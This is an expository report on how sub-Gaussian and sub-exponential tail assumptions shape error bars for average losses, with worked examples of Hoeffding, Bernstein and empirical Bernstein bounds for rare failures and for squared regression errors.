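# Sub-Gaussian and Sub-Exponential Tail Assumptions in Error Bounds for Average Losses

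## Sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential tails: definitions and the two bounds

A concentration bound is an upper limit on the probability that the average of many random quantities lies far from its expected value. Almost every such bound relies on an assumption about the quantities' tails, meaning how fast the probability of an extreme value shrinks as the value grows. The two most common assumptions are that the quantities are sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential. A sub-Gaussian quantity has tails that fall at least as fast as those of a normal (Gaussian) distribution, while the tails of a sub-exponential quantity need only fall as fast as those of an exponential distribution, so extreme values can be more likely.

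A loss is a number that measures how badly a system did on one input; larger is worse. Suppose a tester collects n independent losses X₁, …, Xₙ from one distribution and uses their average X̄ to estimate the true mean loss μ. The tester needs to know how wide an error bar around X̄ must be to miss μ with probability at most δ. The tester chooses δ, the confidence parameter. A value of 0.05 may be enough for a single routine test, while someone who needs thousands of error bars to hold at once may want one in a million.

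If the tester knows only the variance v of a single loss, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a gap of t or more by v/(nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives an error bar of √(v/(nδ)). With 10,000 losses and δ at one in a million, that bar is ten standard deviations of a single loss, which is too wide for almost any purpose. If the losses are exactly normal, a bar of about 0.05 standard deviations is enough. The central limit theorem alone does not justify using the narrower bar for other losses, because it describes the average as n grows without limit. For a fixed n, the normal approximation can be badly off for events as rare as one in a million. A tail assumption can justify a narrower bar at fixed n, but the bar is reliable only to the extent that the assumption is.

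### The Chernoff step

Both standard bounds follow from one short argument, which starts with Markov's inequality: a nonnegative quantity Y reaches a level a > 0 with probability at most E[Y]/a, where E denotes the expected value. The argument applies this inequality to an exponential of the losses, so it needs the moment generating function (MGF), which is E[exp(λX)] as a function of λ. The centred MGF is the MGF of X − μ.

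Take any λ above 0. The average exceeds μ by t or more exactly when exp(λΣ(Xᵢ − μ)) is at least exp(λnt), so Markov's inequality gives

P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt) · E[exp(λΣ(Xᵢ − μ))] = exp(−λnt) · (E[exp(λ(X − μ))])ⁿ.

The last equality uses independence. The exponential turns the sum into a product, and the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. Independence is used only in this step, but the argument fails without it, as it does when the test set is full of near-duplicate inputs. Since the inequality holds for every positive λ, the tester may pick the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. The resulting bound depends on how fast the centred MGF grows.

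Vershynin (2026), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, credits this exponential-moment method to Sergei Bernstein, who used it in the early twentieth century. Herman Chernoff, for whom the step is now named, published his version in 1952, and Wassily Hoeffding published his inequality for bounded quantities in 1963. Jean-Pierre Kahane introduced the sub-Gaussian class in 1960 while studying Fourier series with random coefficients.

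### Two conditions on the moment generating function

A loss is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ.

The right-hand side is exactly the MGF of a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², so the condition compares the loss with a normal distribution at every λ. The name "variance proxy" invites a confusion, because σ² need not be the variance. Liu, Xu and Xing (2026), in *Estimation of the sub-Gaussian Parameter*, write the smallest valid σ² as the highest level of the curve

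L(λ) = (2/λ²) · ln E[exp(λ(X − μ))].

At λ = 0 the height of this curve is the variance, so the proxy is never smaller than the variance. For a normal distribution the curve is flat and the two are equal. For an equal mixture of two normal distributions with mean zero and variances 1 and 2, the variance is 1.5 but the proxy is 2, because the far tail of the wider component makes the curve rise towards 2 as λ grows, without reaching it.

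This dependence on the far tail makes σ² hard to estimate from data. Liu and colleagues prove that no estimator of σ² is uniformly consistent over all sub-Gaussian distributions, even when σ² has a known upper limit. However large the sample, the estimator still has a sizeable error on some distribution in the class. Even for losses that always lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case error shrinks only like 1/√(ln n), so going from a thousand losses to a million cuts it by about 30%. Most error bars therefore use a σ² that comes from outside the sample, often from a known range. By Hoeffding's lemma, a loss that stays within an interval of length R has a σ² of at most R²/4.

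Estimating σ² can still be useful when the tester has good reason to believe the tail is sub-Gaussian. Liu and colleagues study permutation tests, which shuffle the data M times to see what chance alone would produce. Counting shuffles can never give a p-value below 1/(M + 1). An estimated sub-Gaussian tail can give a far smaller one, which helps when a study tests many hypotheses at once and shuffling takes a lot of computation. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumption, since no shuffle reaches that far into the tail. If the distribution is not sub-Gaussian, their estimate of σ² grows without limit as the sample grows, and faster for heavier tails, so this growth is a sign that the assumption is wrong.

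The sub-exponential condition keeps the same inequality and asks for it only near zero. A loss is sub-exponential with parameters (ν, b) if

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²ν²/2) whenever |λ| < 1/b.

An exponential loss with mean 1 is sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian. Its centred MGF is exp(−λ)/(1 − λ) for λ < 1 and infinite for λ ≥ 1, so no σ² can satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition. For |λ| < 1/2, however, the MGF is at most exp(λ²), which makes the loss sub-exponential with ν² = 2 and b = 2. A tester who accepts the narrower range |λ| < 1/4, so that b = 4, can reduce ν² to 1.21, close to the true variance of 1.

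A loss can fail to be sub-Gaussian even if its MGF is finite for every λ. The MGF of a Poisson count, the standard model for the number of rare events in a fixed period, is finite everywhere but grows like the exponential of an exponential, so it eventually exceeds exp(λ²σ²/2) whatever the value of σ². The sub-exponential condition is much weaker. A loss is sub-exponential for some ν and b exactly when its MGF is finite on some interval around zero, because any such MGF, once centred, is close to exp(λ²v/2) near λ = 0, where v is the variance. Every sub-Gaussian loss is sub-exponential, with b as close to zero as one likes.

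Many textbooks define the two classes through tails or moments. Roch and Li (2021), in *Lecture 7*, of a course on high-dimensional probability, set the forms side by side. For a loss with mean zero, each of these is equivalent to the sub-Gaussian condition, for some constant K that may differ from one line to the next:

- P(|X| ≥ t) is at most 2exp(−t²/K²) for every t ≥ 0;
- the p-th root of E|X|ᵖ is at most K√p for every p ≥ 1.

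Under the sub-exponential condition, the tail bound becomes 2exp(−t/K) and the moment bound becomes Kp. Larger p puts more weight on rare large values, so the moment form measures how quickly they come to dominate. From p = 10 to p = 20, the p-th root of the p-th absolute moment rises from 1.98 to 2.76 for a standard normal variable and from 4.53 to 8.30 for an exponential variable with mean 1.

Definitions of a sub-Gaussian tail are equivalent only up to constants, and those constants affect how many samples an error bar requires. One popular measure of a sub-Gaussian tail is the sub-Gaussian norm, the smallest K for which E[exp(X²/K²)] is at most 2. Leskelä and Zhukov (2025), in *Sharp constants relating the sub-Gaussian norm and the sub-Gaussian parameter*, prove that for a mean-zero quantity the smallest valid σ lies between 0.61 times this norm, as for a normal distribution, and 0.83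 times, as for a fair coin scored ±1. A tester who knows only the norm must assume 0.83, which for normal losses inflates σ² and the number of losses needed by a factor of 1.85. Before this result, published upper constants ranged from 1.12 to 2.83, and using the largest would have required about 21 times as many normal losses as necessary. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) similarly notes that the norm notation sometimes leaves unknown constants in the final inequality. The MGF definitions avoid this problem because σ, ν and b appear in the bound itself.

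### The two bounds for an average

With a sub-Gaussian loss, the right-hand side of the Chernoff step is at most exp(−n(λt − λ²σ²/2)). The best choice is λ = t/σ², and it gives

P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt²/(2σ²)) for every t ≥ 0.

With a sub-exponential loss the algebra is the same until λ hits its ceiling. Rinaldo and Frisoli (2016), in *Lecture 3*, of an advanced statistics course, go through the two cases. The best λ is now t/ν², which the condition allows as long as it is below 1/b, in other words as long as t is below ν²/b. For larger t the best the tester can do is push λ up to 1/b. The exponent for one loss is then −t/b + ν²/(2b²), and since t is at least ν²/b, this is at most −t/(2b). For an average of n losses the result is

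P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt²/(2ν²)) for t up to ν²/b, and exp(−nt/(2b)) beyond.

The two pieces meet at t = ν²/b, where both equal exp(−nν²/(2b²)). This switch point does not depend on n when all the losses share the same ν and b. (The general formula for averages in these lecture notes omits a division by n from the switch point, but their worked example, an average of squared normal variables, includes it.) Both MGF conditions also cover negative λ, so the same bounds hold for the probability that the average falls below μ by t or more. A two-sided error bar uses δ/2 in place of δ.

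Setting each bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the error bars:

- sub-Gaussian: √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n);
- sub-exponential: the larger of √(2ν² ln(1/δ)/n) and 2b ln(1/δ)/n.

The second sub-exponential term is larger than the first once ln(1/δ) exceeds nν²/(2b²). Below that threshold, a sub-exponential loss gets an error bar of the same form as a sub-Gaussian one, and halving the bar's width takes four times as many losses. Above it, the width grows in proportion to ln(1/δ) instead of its square root, but doubling n halves the width.

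Whether the weaker assumption gives a larger error bound therefore depends on both n and δ. Take the exponential loss with mean 1, for which ν² = 2 and b = 2. With 1,000 losses, the second term is larger only when ln(1/δ) exceeds 250, which requires δ below about 10⁻¹⁰⁸, far smaller than any tester would ask for. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the error bound is 0.24. With 20 losses, the second term is larger once ln(1/δ) exceeds 5, or δ falls below about 0.007. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 1.66 and the second is 2.76, so the tester must use 2.76, which is more than twice the true mean.

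Part of that width comes from simplifying the formula. If the tester keeps the exact exponent at λ = 1/b, the largest allowed value, instead of rounding it to −t/(2b), the threshold becomes b ln(1/δ)/n + ν²/(2b), which is 1.88 in this example. Using the exact MGF of the exponential distribution lowers it to 1.67. The textbook form is safe, but it can be more than 50% too wide for small samples and very small δ.

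The switch between regimes reflects a change in how a bad average arises. *Lecture 8* (Roch and Johnson, 2021), from the same course as Roch and Li, describes sums of sub-exponential variables as having sub-Gaussian tails for small deviations and heavier, exponential tails for large ones. An average a little above μ usually contains many losses that are each slightly too high. With exponential-type tails, an average very far above μ can also come from one enormous loss, and the linear term in the exponent accounts for this.

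When independent losses come from different distributions with parameters (νᵢ, bᵢ), the bound in Duchi's *Concentration inequalities and tail bounds* uses the average of the νᵢ² as ν² and the largest bᵢ as b. A small group of inputs whose losses have unusually long tails therefore barely changes ν² but sets b for the entire test. This group may have no noticeable effect on the error bar at moderate δ, but it determines the bar's width at very small δ.

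### Heavy tails, and the other meaning of "subexponential"

Some losses satisfy neither condition. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential distribution, and they show that this is equivalent to having an infinite MGF for every λ > 0. For such a loss the Chernoff step still holds, but its right-hand side is always infinite, so it gives no useful bound. The Pareto distribution, with its power-law tail, is the standard example. The lognormal distribution is also heavy-tailed, although all its moments are finite, so finite moments do not make a loss sub-exponential.

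Multiplying light-tailed variables can also produce a heavy tail. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, show that the product of two independent exponential variables is heavy-tailed, as is the product of three independent normal variables. A loss that multiplies several light-tailed factors, such as the probability of failure, the number of people affected and the cost per person, may therefore need its own tail check even when each factor passes.

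| Class | Centred MGF | Growth of the p-th root of E\|X\|ᵖ | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ | at most like √p | normal, uniform, a coin scored ±1, any loss with fixed upper and lower limits |
| Sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian | at most exp(λ²ν²/2), but only for λ near zero | at most like p | exponential, gamma, chi-squared, Poisson, geometric |
| Heavy-tailed | infinite for every λ above 0 | faster than p, or infinite from some p onwards | Pareto, lognormal, Weibull with shape parameter below 1 |

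For the first row, knowing only that a loss is sub-Gaussian can mislead. Any bounded loss is sub-Gaussian, even one that follows a power law up to a cap of a million. The variance proxy of such a loss may be so large that the error bar is useless at any realistic sample size.

The word "subexponential" can mislead, because an older literature uses it for almost the opposite property. Goldie and Klüppelberg, in *Subexponential Distributions*, trace that usage to a 1964 paper by Chistyakov and define the class through sums of positive variables. A distribution belongs to it if, for very large x, the sum of n independent draws exceeds x with practically the same probability as the largest single draw does. Foss and colleagues call this the principle of a single big jump, meaning that a huge total comes from one huge term. Every distribution in the class has an infinite MGF for all positive λ,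 and its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, hence the name. Actuaries use the class to model insurance claims from fires and storms, which can include very large losses.

In statistics and learning theory, "sub-exponential" refers to the light-tailed condition with parameters (ν, b), while actuaries use the word for a class of heavy-tailed distributions. No distribution satisfies both definitions. Exponential losses satisfy only the light-tailed one, and Pareto and lognormal losses satisfy only the heavy-tailed one. Usage varies even within the light-tailed sense, and *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* (2024) distinguishes "strictly" from "broadly" subexponential tails. Authors in both groups omit the hyphen, so readers can't use it to tell which meaning is intended. They can check the MGF instead, which must be finite near zero under the light-tailed definition and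 is infinite for every positive λ under the heavy-tailed one. This report always uses "sub-exponential" in the light-tailed sense.

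## A failure that happens once in ten thousand runs

The simplest loss is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose a system fails with probability p = 0.0001 and a tester makes n = 100,000 independent runs. The sample average is the share of runs that failed. Its expected value is p, which corresponds to ten failures, and the variance of a single loss is p(1 − p), almost exactly 0.0001. The tester wants a one-sided error bar at δ = 0.01, meaning a distance by which the average will miss p in a given direction with probability at most 1%.

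The loss stays between 0 and 1, so the sub-Gaussian assumption holds, but it still leads to an error bar that is many times too wide.

### Hoeffding's lemma

The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) contain a short proof of Hoeffding's lemma, which gives a loss confined to an interval of length R a variance proxy of R²/4. Write

ψ(λ) = ln E[exp(λ(X − μ))].

For every λ, ψ(λ) is at most λ²R²/8. At λ = 0, both ψ and its first derivative are zero, because X − μ has mean zero. The second derivative ψ″(λ) is the variance of X under the distribution obtained by multiplying the probability of each value x by exp(λx) and rescaling so that the total is 1. This distribution still lies on an interval of length R, so no point is further than R/2 from the midpoint. The variance is no larger than the mean squared distance from the midpoint, so ψ″(λ) is at most R²/4. Integrating this bound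 twice from zero gives the result.

With σ² = R²/4, the sub-Gaussian bound for an average becomes Hoeffding's inequality,

P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/R²),

and the error bar is R√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For the rare failure, R = 1 and the bar is 0.0048, which is 48 times p. A tester who saw the expected ten failures could report only that the system fails less than about once in 200 runs. To bring the bar down to 0.0001, the size of p itself, the tester would need about 230 million runs.

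Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, derived bounds whose constant depends only on the endpoints of each loss's range, so a system that fails once in ten thousand runs gets the same error bar as one that fails every second run. Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds*, point out that Hoeffding's bound in effect uses the largest variance the range allows. For a loss between 0 and 1 that is 0.25, the variance of a fair coin flip. The rare failure has a variance about 2,500 times smaller. Width scales with the square root of variance, so the error bar is about 50 times wider than one based on a normal distribution with the right variance.

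### The best variance proxy for a yes-or-no loss

An obvious repair is to keep the sub-Gaussian assumption and replace 0.25 with the smallest proxy that is valid for this particular loss. That number is known exactly. Kearns and Saul (1998), in *Large Deviation Methods for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, needed it to bound probabilities in large networks of yes-or-no variables, such as diseases and their symptoms. For a loss that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the smallest proxy is

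σ² = (1 − 2p) / (2 ln((1 − p)/p)).

Kearns and Saul only sketched a proof. Berend and Kontorovich (2012) report in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* that they could not complete the sketch, so they proved the inequality in a different way. Buldygin and Moskvichova (2013) also found the exact value in *The sub-Gaussian norm of a binary random variable*.

At p = 0.0001 the formula gives a best proxy of 0.054. This is less than a quarter of Hoeffding's 0.25 but still 543 times the variance, and the error bar is 0.0022, or 22 times p. The mismatch is worse for rarer failures. At one failure in a million, the variance is 100 times smaller than at one in ten thousand, but the best proxy is only a third smaller, at 0.036, because it depends on p through a logarithm.

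The proxy is so large because the sub-Gaussian condition is hardest to satisfy at the peak of the curve L(λ), which starts at the variance when λ = 0. Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019), in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, show that the curve's slope at zero is a third of the third central moment. Any loss with a nonzero third central moment therefore has a proxy above its variance. Among yes-or-no losses, only the fair coin has a proxy equal to its variance. They also prove that the curve for a yes-or-no loss has a single peak, a problem Berend and Kontorovich had left open.

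The peak is at λ = 2 ln((1 − p)/p), which is 18.4 here. The Chernoff step for a sub-Gaussian bound with proxy σ² uses λ = t/σ². With the smallest valid σ², λ = 18.4 corresponds to a deviation of t = 1 − 2p, a test in which 99.99% of runs fail. The proxy has to be large enough to cover that event, and the same proxy applies when a tester wants a 1% error bar and is interested in perhaps twenty failures in 100,000 runs.

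Making the loss symmetric does not solve the problem. Arbel and colleagues consider a quantity that equals −1 or 1 with equal probabilities and is otherwise 0. Its variance proxy also exceeds its variance whenever the two nonzero outcomes have a total probability below one third.

### Bernstein's inequality

The sub-exponential condition constrains the MGF only for λ near zero, so it can leave the peak at 18.4 out of account. Bernstein's inequality for bounded losses takes advantage of this. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) includes a full proof, which changes one step of Hoeffding's argument. Suppose X − μ never exceeds a in absolute value and has variance v. For k ≥ 2, each factor of |X − μ| beyond the second is at most a, so E|X − μ|ᵏ is at most aᵏ⁻²v. Expanding the exponential as a power series and applying this to each term gives

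E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ 1 + (v/a²)(exp(λa) − 1 − λa) ≤ exp((v/a²)(exp(λa) − 1 − λa)).

For small λ, the bracket is close to λ²a²/2 and the whole bound is close to exp(λ²v/2), the MGF of a normal distribution with the true variance. The range a matters only as λ grows. The best choice in the Chernoff step is λ = (1/a) ln(1 + at/v), and after one simplification the result is

P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2v + 2at/3)).

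This bound has the two regimes of any sub-exponential loss, with the variance dominating the denominator for small t and the range for large t. In the notation of the sub-exponential condition, the results that Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif collect imply that a bounded loss satisfies it with ν² = 2v and b = 2a/3. They also state Bernstein's inequality as an error bar, slightly sharper than the one obtained by inverting the formula above:

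√(2v ln(1/δ)/n) + a ln(1/δ)/(3n).

For the rare failure, v is 0.0001 and a is 1. The first term is 0.000096 and the second is 0.000015, so the bar is 0.00011. This is about 43 times narrower than Hoeffding's bar and close to the best possible. Under the exact binomial distribution, the probability of 19 or more failures is 0.7% and the probability of 18 or more is 1.4%, so no valid bar in this direction can be much below 0.00009.

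| Bound | What it uses | Error bar at n = 100,000 | Runs needed for a bar of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | range only, σ² = 0.25 | 0.0048 | 230 million |
| Best sub-Gaussian proxy | σ² = 0.054 | 0.0022 | 50 million |
| Bernstein | variance 0.0001 and range | 0.00011 | 120,000 |

The sub-exponential condition is weaker than the sub-Gaussian one but gives a better bound here, because its main constant can be close to the variance, while the sub-Gaussian constant reflects events that the tester will never see. At the 1% error bar, the Chernoff step uses λ of about 0.75, where the curve L(λ) is only 1.3 times the variance.

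Bernstein's inequality loses this advantage once t exceeds about 0.16, where the best sub-Gaussian proxy gives a smaller probability in the formula for P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) above. In 100,000 runs, that would mean more than 16,000 failures, and both bounds put the chance of that at around exp(−24,000). But some problems do depend on the sharp proxy. Berend and Kontorovich use it to study the missing mass, the total probability of all outcomes that have not appeared in a sample. They prove that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε with probability at most exp(−nε²), and they cite earlier work showing that the Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities are inadequate for bounds of this order in n.

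Bernstein's inequality gives the greatest gain when failures are rare relative to the size of the test. Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif note that when v is of order 1/n, both terms of the Bernstein bar are of order 1/n, whereas Hoeffding's bar is of order 1/√n. This is the case when the expected number of failures stays fixed as the test grows. If the system were ten times more reliable and the test ten times longer, the tester would still expect ten failures, but Bernstein's bar would shrink by a factor of 10 and Hoeffding's by a factor of only 3.2.

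### When the tester does not know the variance

The Bernstein bar contains v, and for a yes-or-no loss v is p(1 − p). The tester cannot plug in the quantity that the test is meant to find. For yes-or-no losses there is a way round this. The dangerous error is an average that is too low, since it makes the system look safer than it is, and in that direction the tail is lighter. A lemma of Berend and Kontorovich, with the roles of success and failure exchanged, shows that when p is at most one half the centred MGF is at most exp(λ²p(1 − p)/2) for every negative λ. Below the mean, the variance is a valid proxy after all, and Bernstein's second term is unnecessary:

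P(p − X̄ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2p(1 − p))).

The tester can now rule out every value of p that makes the observed average too unlikely. With ten failures in 100,000 runs, p is below 0.00025 at 99% confidence. The exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 0.00020.

For a loss that takes many values between 0 and 1, such as a graded score, there is no such formula linking the variance to the mean. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace v with the sample variance Vₙ, which the tester can compute. With probability at least 1 − δ,

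μ − X̄ ≤ √(2Vₙ ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Their proof first shows that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) with probability at most δ. Substituting this into the Bernstein bar adds 2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1) to the old second term, ln(1/δ)/(3n), which explains the 7/3. The 2 inside the logarithm appears because the proof splits δ equally between two possible failures, one in the variance estimate and one in the average.

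With ten failures, the empirical Bernstein bar is 0.00023 and the upper limit on p is 0.00033. Because the variance is unknown, the bar is twice as wide as Bernstein's, but it is still about 20 times narrower than Hoeffding's. Maurer and Pontil wanted the bound mainly for choosing between models. If two models have the same average loss on a sample, the average with the smaller sample variance is more trustworthy, so they propose adding a penalty proportional to √(Vₙ/n) to each model's average loss before comparing them.

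### No failures observed

Suppose the tester sees no failures. The sample variance is then zero, but substituting it for v in the Bernstein bar gives an invalid limit of ln(1/δ)/(3n), or 0.000015. A system with p = 0.00003 completes 100,000 runs without a failure about 5% of the time, five times more often than δ allows. The empirical Bernstein bar stays valid because its second term is seven times larger, and splitting δ increases it further, to 0.00012.

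The exact limit needs no inequality. A system that fails with probability p passes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is close to ln(1/δ)/n.

At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which gives the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in n trials, its probability is below 3/n with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and medical researchers use it for side effects that a trial did not find. If a drug trial has 1,500 patients and no case of a side effect, the rate is below 1 in 500 with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact formula over the rule because the formula works for any significance level. At δ = 0.01 the numerator is 4.6, so 100,000 clean runs put p below 0.000046. Hoeffding's error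 bar for the same data is about 100 times larger.

The formula can also be solved for the number of runs a test needs. To show that p is below 0.0001, the tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure at 95% confidence, or 46,000 at 99%. If one run fails, the 95% requirement rises to about 47,000.

These limits are based only on the failures that the tester recorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero detected events that a treatment is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for events, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same caution applies to a system test. If the tester's checks catch only half of all failures, 100,000 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 50,000 clean runs with perfect checks, and the limit on p doubles.

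### The same failure at a cost of a million

If each failure now has a loss of 1,000,000 and each success has a loss of 0, the true mean loss is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100. The loss is still bounded, so it is sub-Gaussian by Hoeffding's lemma, with a variance proxy of 2.5 × 10¹¹.

Suppose the tester can do only 1,000 runs. With probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.90, there are no failures and the sample average is 0. With probability 0.09 there is exactly one failure and the average is 1,000, ten times the true mean of 100. With probability 0.005 there are two or more failures and the average is at least 2,000. No possible average is closer to the true mean than 0 is. Hoeffding's error bar is correct, but it is 48,000, which is 480 times the true mean. Bernstein's error bar, computed with the true variance, is about 2,500.

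The relative error depends on np, the expected number of failures in the test, which is 0.1 here. Multiplying every loss by a million also multiplies the mean and every error bar by a million, so the relative error is the same as for the yes-or-no loss in 1,000 runs. The size of the loss from a failure matters because it makes a very rare event account for most of the mean. Suppose successful runs also have small losses, spread evenly between 0 and 2. In nine tests out of ten, no run fails, and the average of 1,000 losses is close to 1 with a standard error of about 0.02, while the true mean is about 101. The losses in such a test look well behaved, with no sign that the error bar is too small by a factor of thousands.

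A heavy-tailed loss causes the same trouble. When the average of 1,000 million-cost losses is above zero, one failure accounts for all of it 95% of the time, much like the single big jump that defines the heavy-tailed class used by actuaries. The moments also resemble those of a heavy-tailed loss at first. The square root of E[X²] is 10,000 and the fourth root of E[X⁴] is 100,000, a tenfold rise, while the rise for an exponential loss is less than 60%. The growth levels off towards the cap of a million only for much higher moments. The loss is sub-Gaussian because of that cap, but a tester with 1,000 runs has almost no chance of seeing the cap's effect.

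With more runs, the loss gradually behaves more like a light-tailed one. At 100,000 runs the tester expects ten failures, and the standard deviation of the average is about 32% of the mean. At a million runs it is 10%. The variance, and therefore the number of runs needed, is finite and known only because the example fixes p and the cost. A tester who has seen 1,000 zeros can say with 99% confidence that the mean loss is below about 4,600, but this figure relies on knowing that a failure costs exactly a million. Without a limit on the cost, the 1,000 zeros give no upper limit on the mean, since no estimator can detect an event that is missing from the sample.

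## The average squared error of a regression model

A regression model predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and its residual on one input is the true value minus the prediction. The usual loss is the square of the residual, which may have no largest possible value. In that case, Hoeffding's inequality and Bernstein's inequality for bounded losses give no bound on the error.

Suppose the residuals are independent and standard normal. Write Z for one residual and X = Z² for its squared error. X has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, with mean 1 and variance 2. A tester averages n = 10 squared errors and wants to know how likely the average is to exceed 4, which is four times the true mean. The sum of the ten errors is chi-squared with ten degrees of freedom, so the probability has an exact formula:

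P(X̄ > 4) = e⁻²⁰ · (1 + 20 + 20²/2 + 20³/6 + 20⁴/24) = 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

In practice residuals are rarely exactly normal, so a tester has to rely on bounds. Here the exact value shows how tight each bound is.

### An MGF that is infinite from one half onwards

The centred MGF is an integral over the normal density:

E[exp(λ(Z² − 1))] = e^(−λ) · (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−(1 − 2λ)z²/2) dz = e^(−λ)/√(1 − 2λ).

The calculation works only for λ < 1/2. When λ ≥ 1/2, the integrand does not decrease as z grows, so the integral is infinite. The sub-Gaussian condition requires a finite MGF at every λ, so no variance proxy exists.

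Putting the true variance, 2, into the sub-Gaussian formula gives exp(−10 · 3²/(2 · 2)) = 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too small by a factor of 100,000. A tester might make this mistake, perhaps because the central limit theorem makes the average look normal. The formula fails because its Chernoff step uses λ = t/σ² = 3/2, and at that λ the MGF of a squared error is infinite.

The same formula is safe closer to the mean, but becomes unsafe when a small sample is combined with a very small δ. With ten errors, it overstates the exact probability until the average reaches about 2.4, which has a probability of about 0.8%, and understates it beyond that. An error bar at δ = 0.05 is therefore safe. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives a bar of 2.35, but the average exceeds its mean by more than that about 220 times in a million instead of once. With 1,000 errors, the bar at δ = 10⁻⁶ is 0.235 and a bar of about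 0.227 would be enough, so the formula is safe.

### How the exponent turns from quadratic to linear

The sub-exponential condition needs a limit on the MGF near zero only. Laurent and Massart (2000), in *Estimation of a Quadratic Functional*, derived a convenient one while estimating the squared length of an unknown signal from noisy observations, a problem in which the noise contributes a chi-squared sum. For λ between 0 and 1/2, the logarithm of the centred MGF is

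−λ − ½ ln(1 − 2λ) = 2λ² · (1/2 + 2λ/3 + (2λ)²/4 + …) ≤ λ²/(1 − 2λ).

The inequality follows from replacing each of the denominators 2, 3, 4, … by 2 and summing the geometric series. For 0 < λ < 1/4, the factor 1 − 2λ is above one half, so the right-hand side is below 2λ². For negative λ, the logarithm is at most λ². The squared error is therefore sub-exponential with ν = 2 and b = 4. *Advanced Statistical Theory* (Rinaldo and Podkopaev, 2019) gives the same values.

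With these parameters, the exponent for one loss in the Chernoff step is −λt + 2λ², for λ below 1/4. When t is below 1, the best λ is t/4 and the exponent is −t²/8. From t = 1 on, λ stays at its limit of 1/4 and the exponent is −t/4 + 1/8, which is linear in t. The form changes because the exponent's slope in t is −λ at the best λ. While the best λ grows with t, each equal increase in t lowers the bound by a larger factor than the last, and once λ reaches its limit, that factor stays constant.

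For the tester's question, t = 3 and the exponent is 10 · (−3/4 + 1/8) = −6.25, so the bound is 0.0019. The textbook form of the linear piece, −t/(2b), gives an exponent of −3.75 and a bound of 0.024, about twelve times as large.

The ceiling of 1/4 on λ is chosen partly for convenience, but the linear regime does not depend on that choice. With the exact MGF, the best λ is t/(2(1 + t)), which approaches 1/2 as t grows but never reaches it, so no bound from the Chernoff step can fall faster than exp(−nt/2). The true probability does not fall faster either, because the tail of a single squared normal variable behaves like exp(−x/2).

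### Which bounds are valid and which are tight

Putting the exact MGF into the Chernoff step gives

P(X̄ − 1 ≥ t) ≤ exp(−n(t − ln(1 + t))/2).

At t = 3 the Chernoff bound is smallest at λ = 3/8, where it equals 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 18 times the exact probability. The remaining gap comes from Markov's inequality. The ratio of the bound to the exact probability grows only like √n, while the probability shrinks exponentially in n, so the bound's exponent is correct to leading order.

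Laurent and Massart's bound uses λ²/(1 − 2λ) in place of the exact logarithm and then chooses the best λ. Stated for an average of n squared errors, it gives

P(X̄ − 1 ≥ 2√(x/n) + 2x/n) ≤ e^(−x) for every x > 0.

Setting x = ln(1/δ) turns this bound into an error bar. The first term equals the error bar that the sub-Gaussian formula gives with the true variance, and the second is what the heavier tail adds. With ten errors and δ = 10⁻⁶, the terms are 2.35 and 2.76, for a total of 5.11, while the exact error bar is 3.69. With 1,000 errors and the same δ, the terms are 0.235 and 0.028.

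*Refining Concentration for Gaussian Quadratic Chaos* (Moshksar, 2024) tightens the bound by replacing 1 − 2λ with 1 − 2*a*λ, where *a* is between 2/3 and 1. This fits the logarithm more closely, but it holds only for λ up to a limit that depends on *a*. The tester chooses *a* to suit the deviation. In the example, the best *a* is about 0.77, and the resulting bound is almost as small as the one from the exact MGF.

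| Method | Value for P(X̄ > 4), n = 10 | Valid upper bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chi-squared calculation | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | exact |
| Sub-Gaussian formula with σ² = 2 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | no |
| Chernoff step with the exact MGF | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | yes |
| Moshksar | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | yes |
| Laurent and Massart | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | yes |
| ν = 2, b = 4, before simplifying | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | yes |
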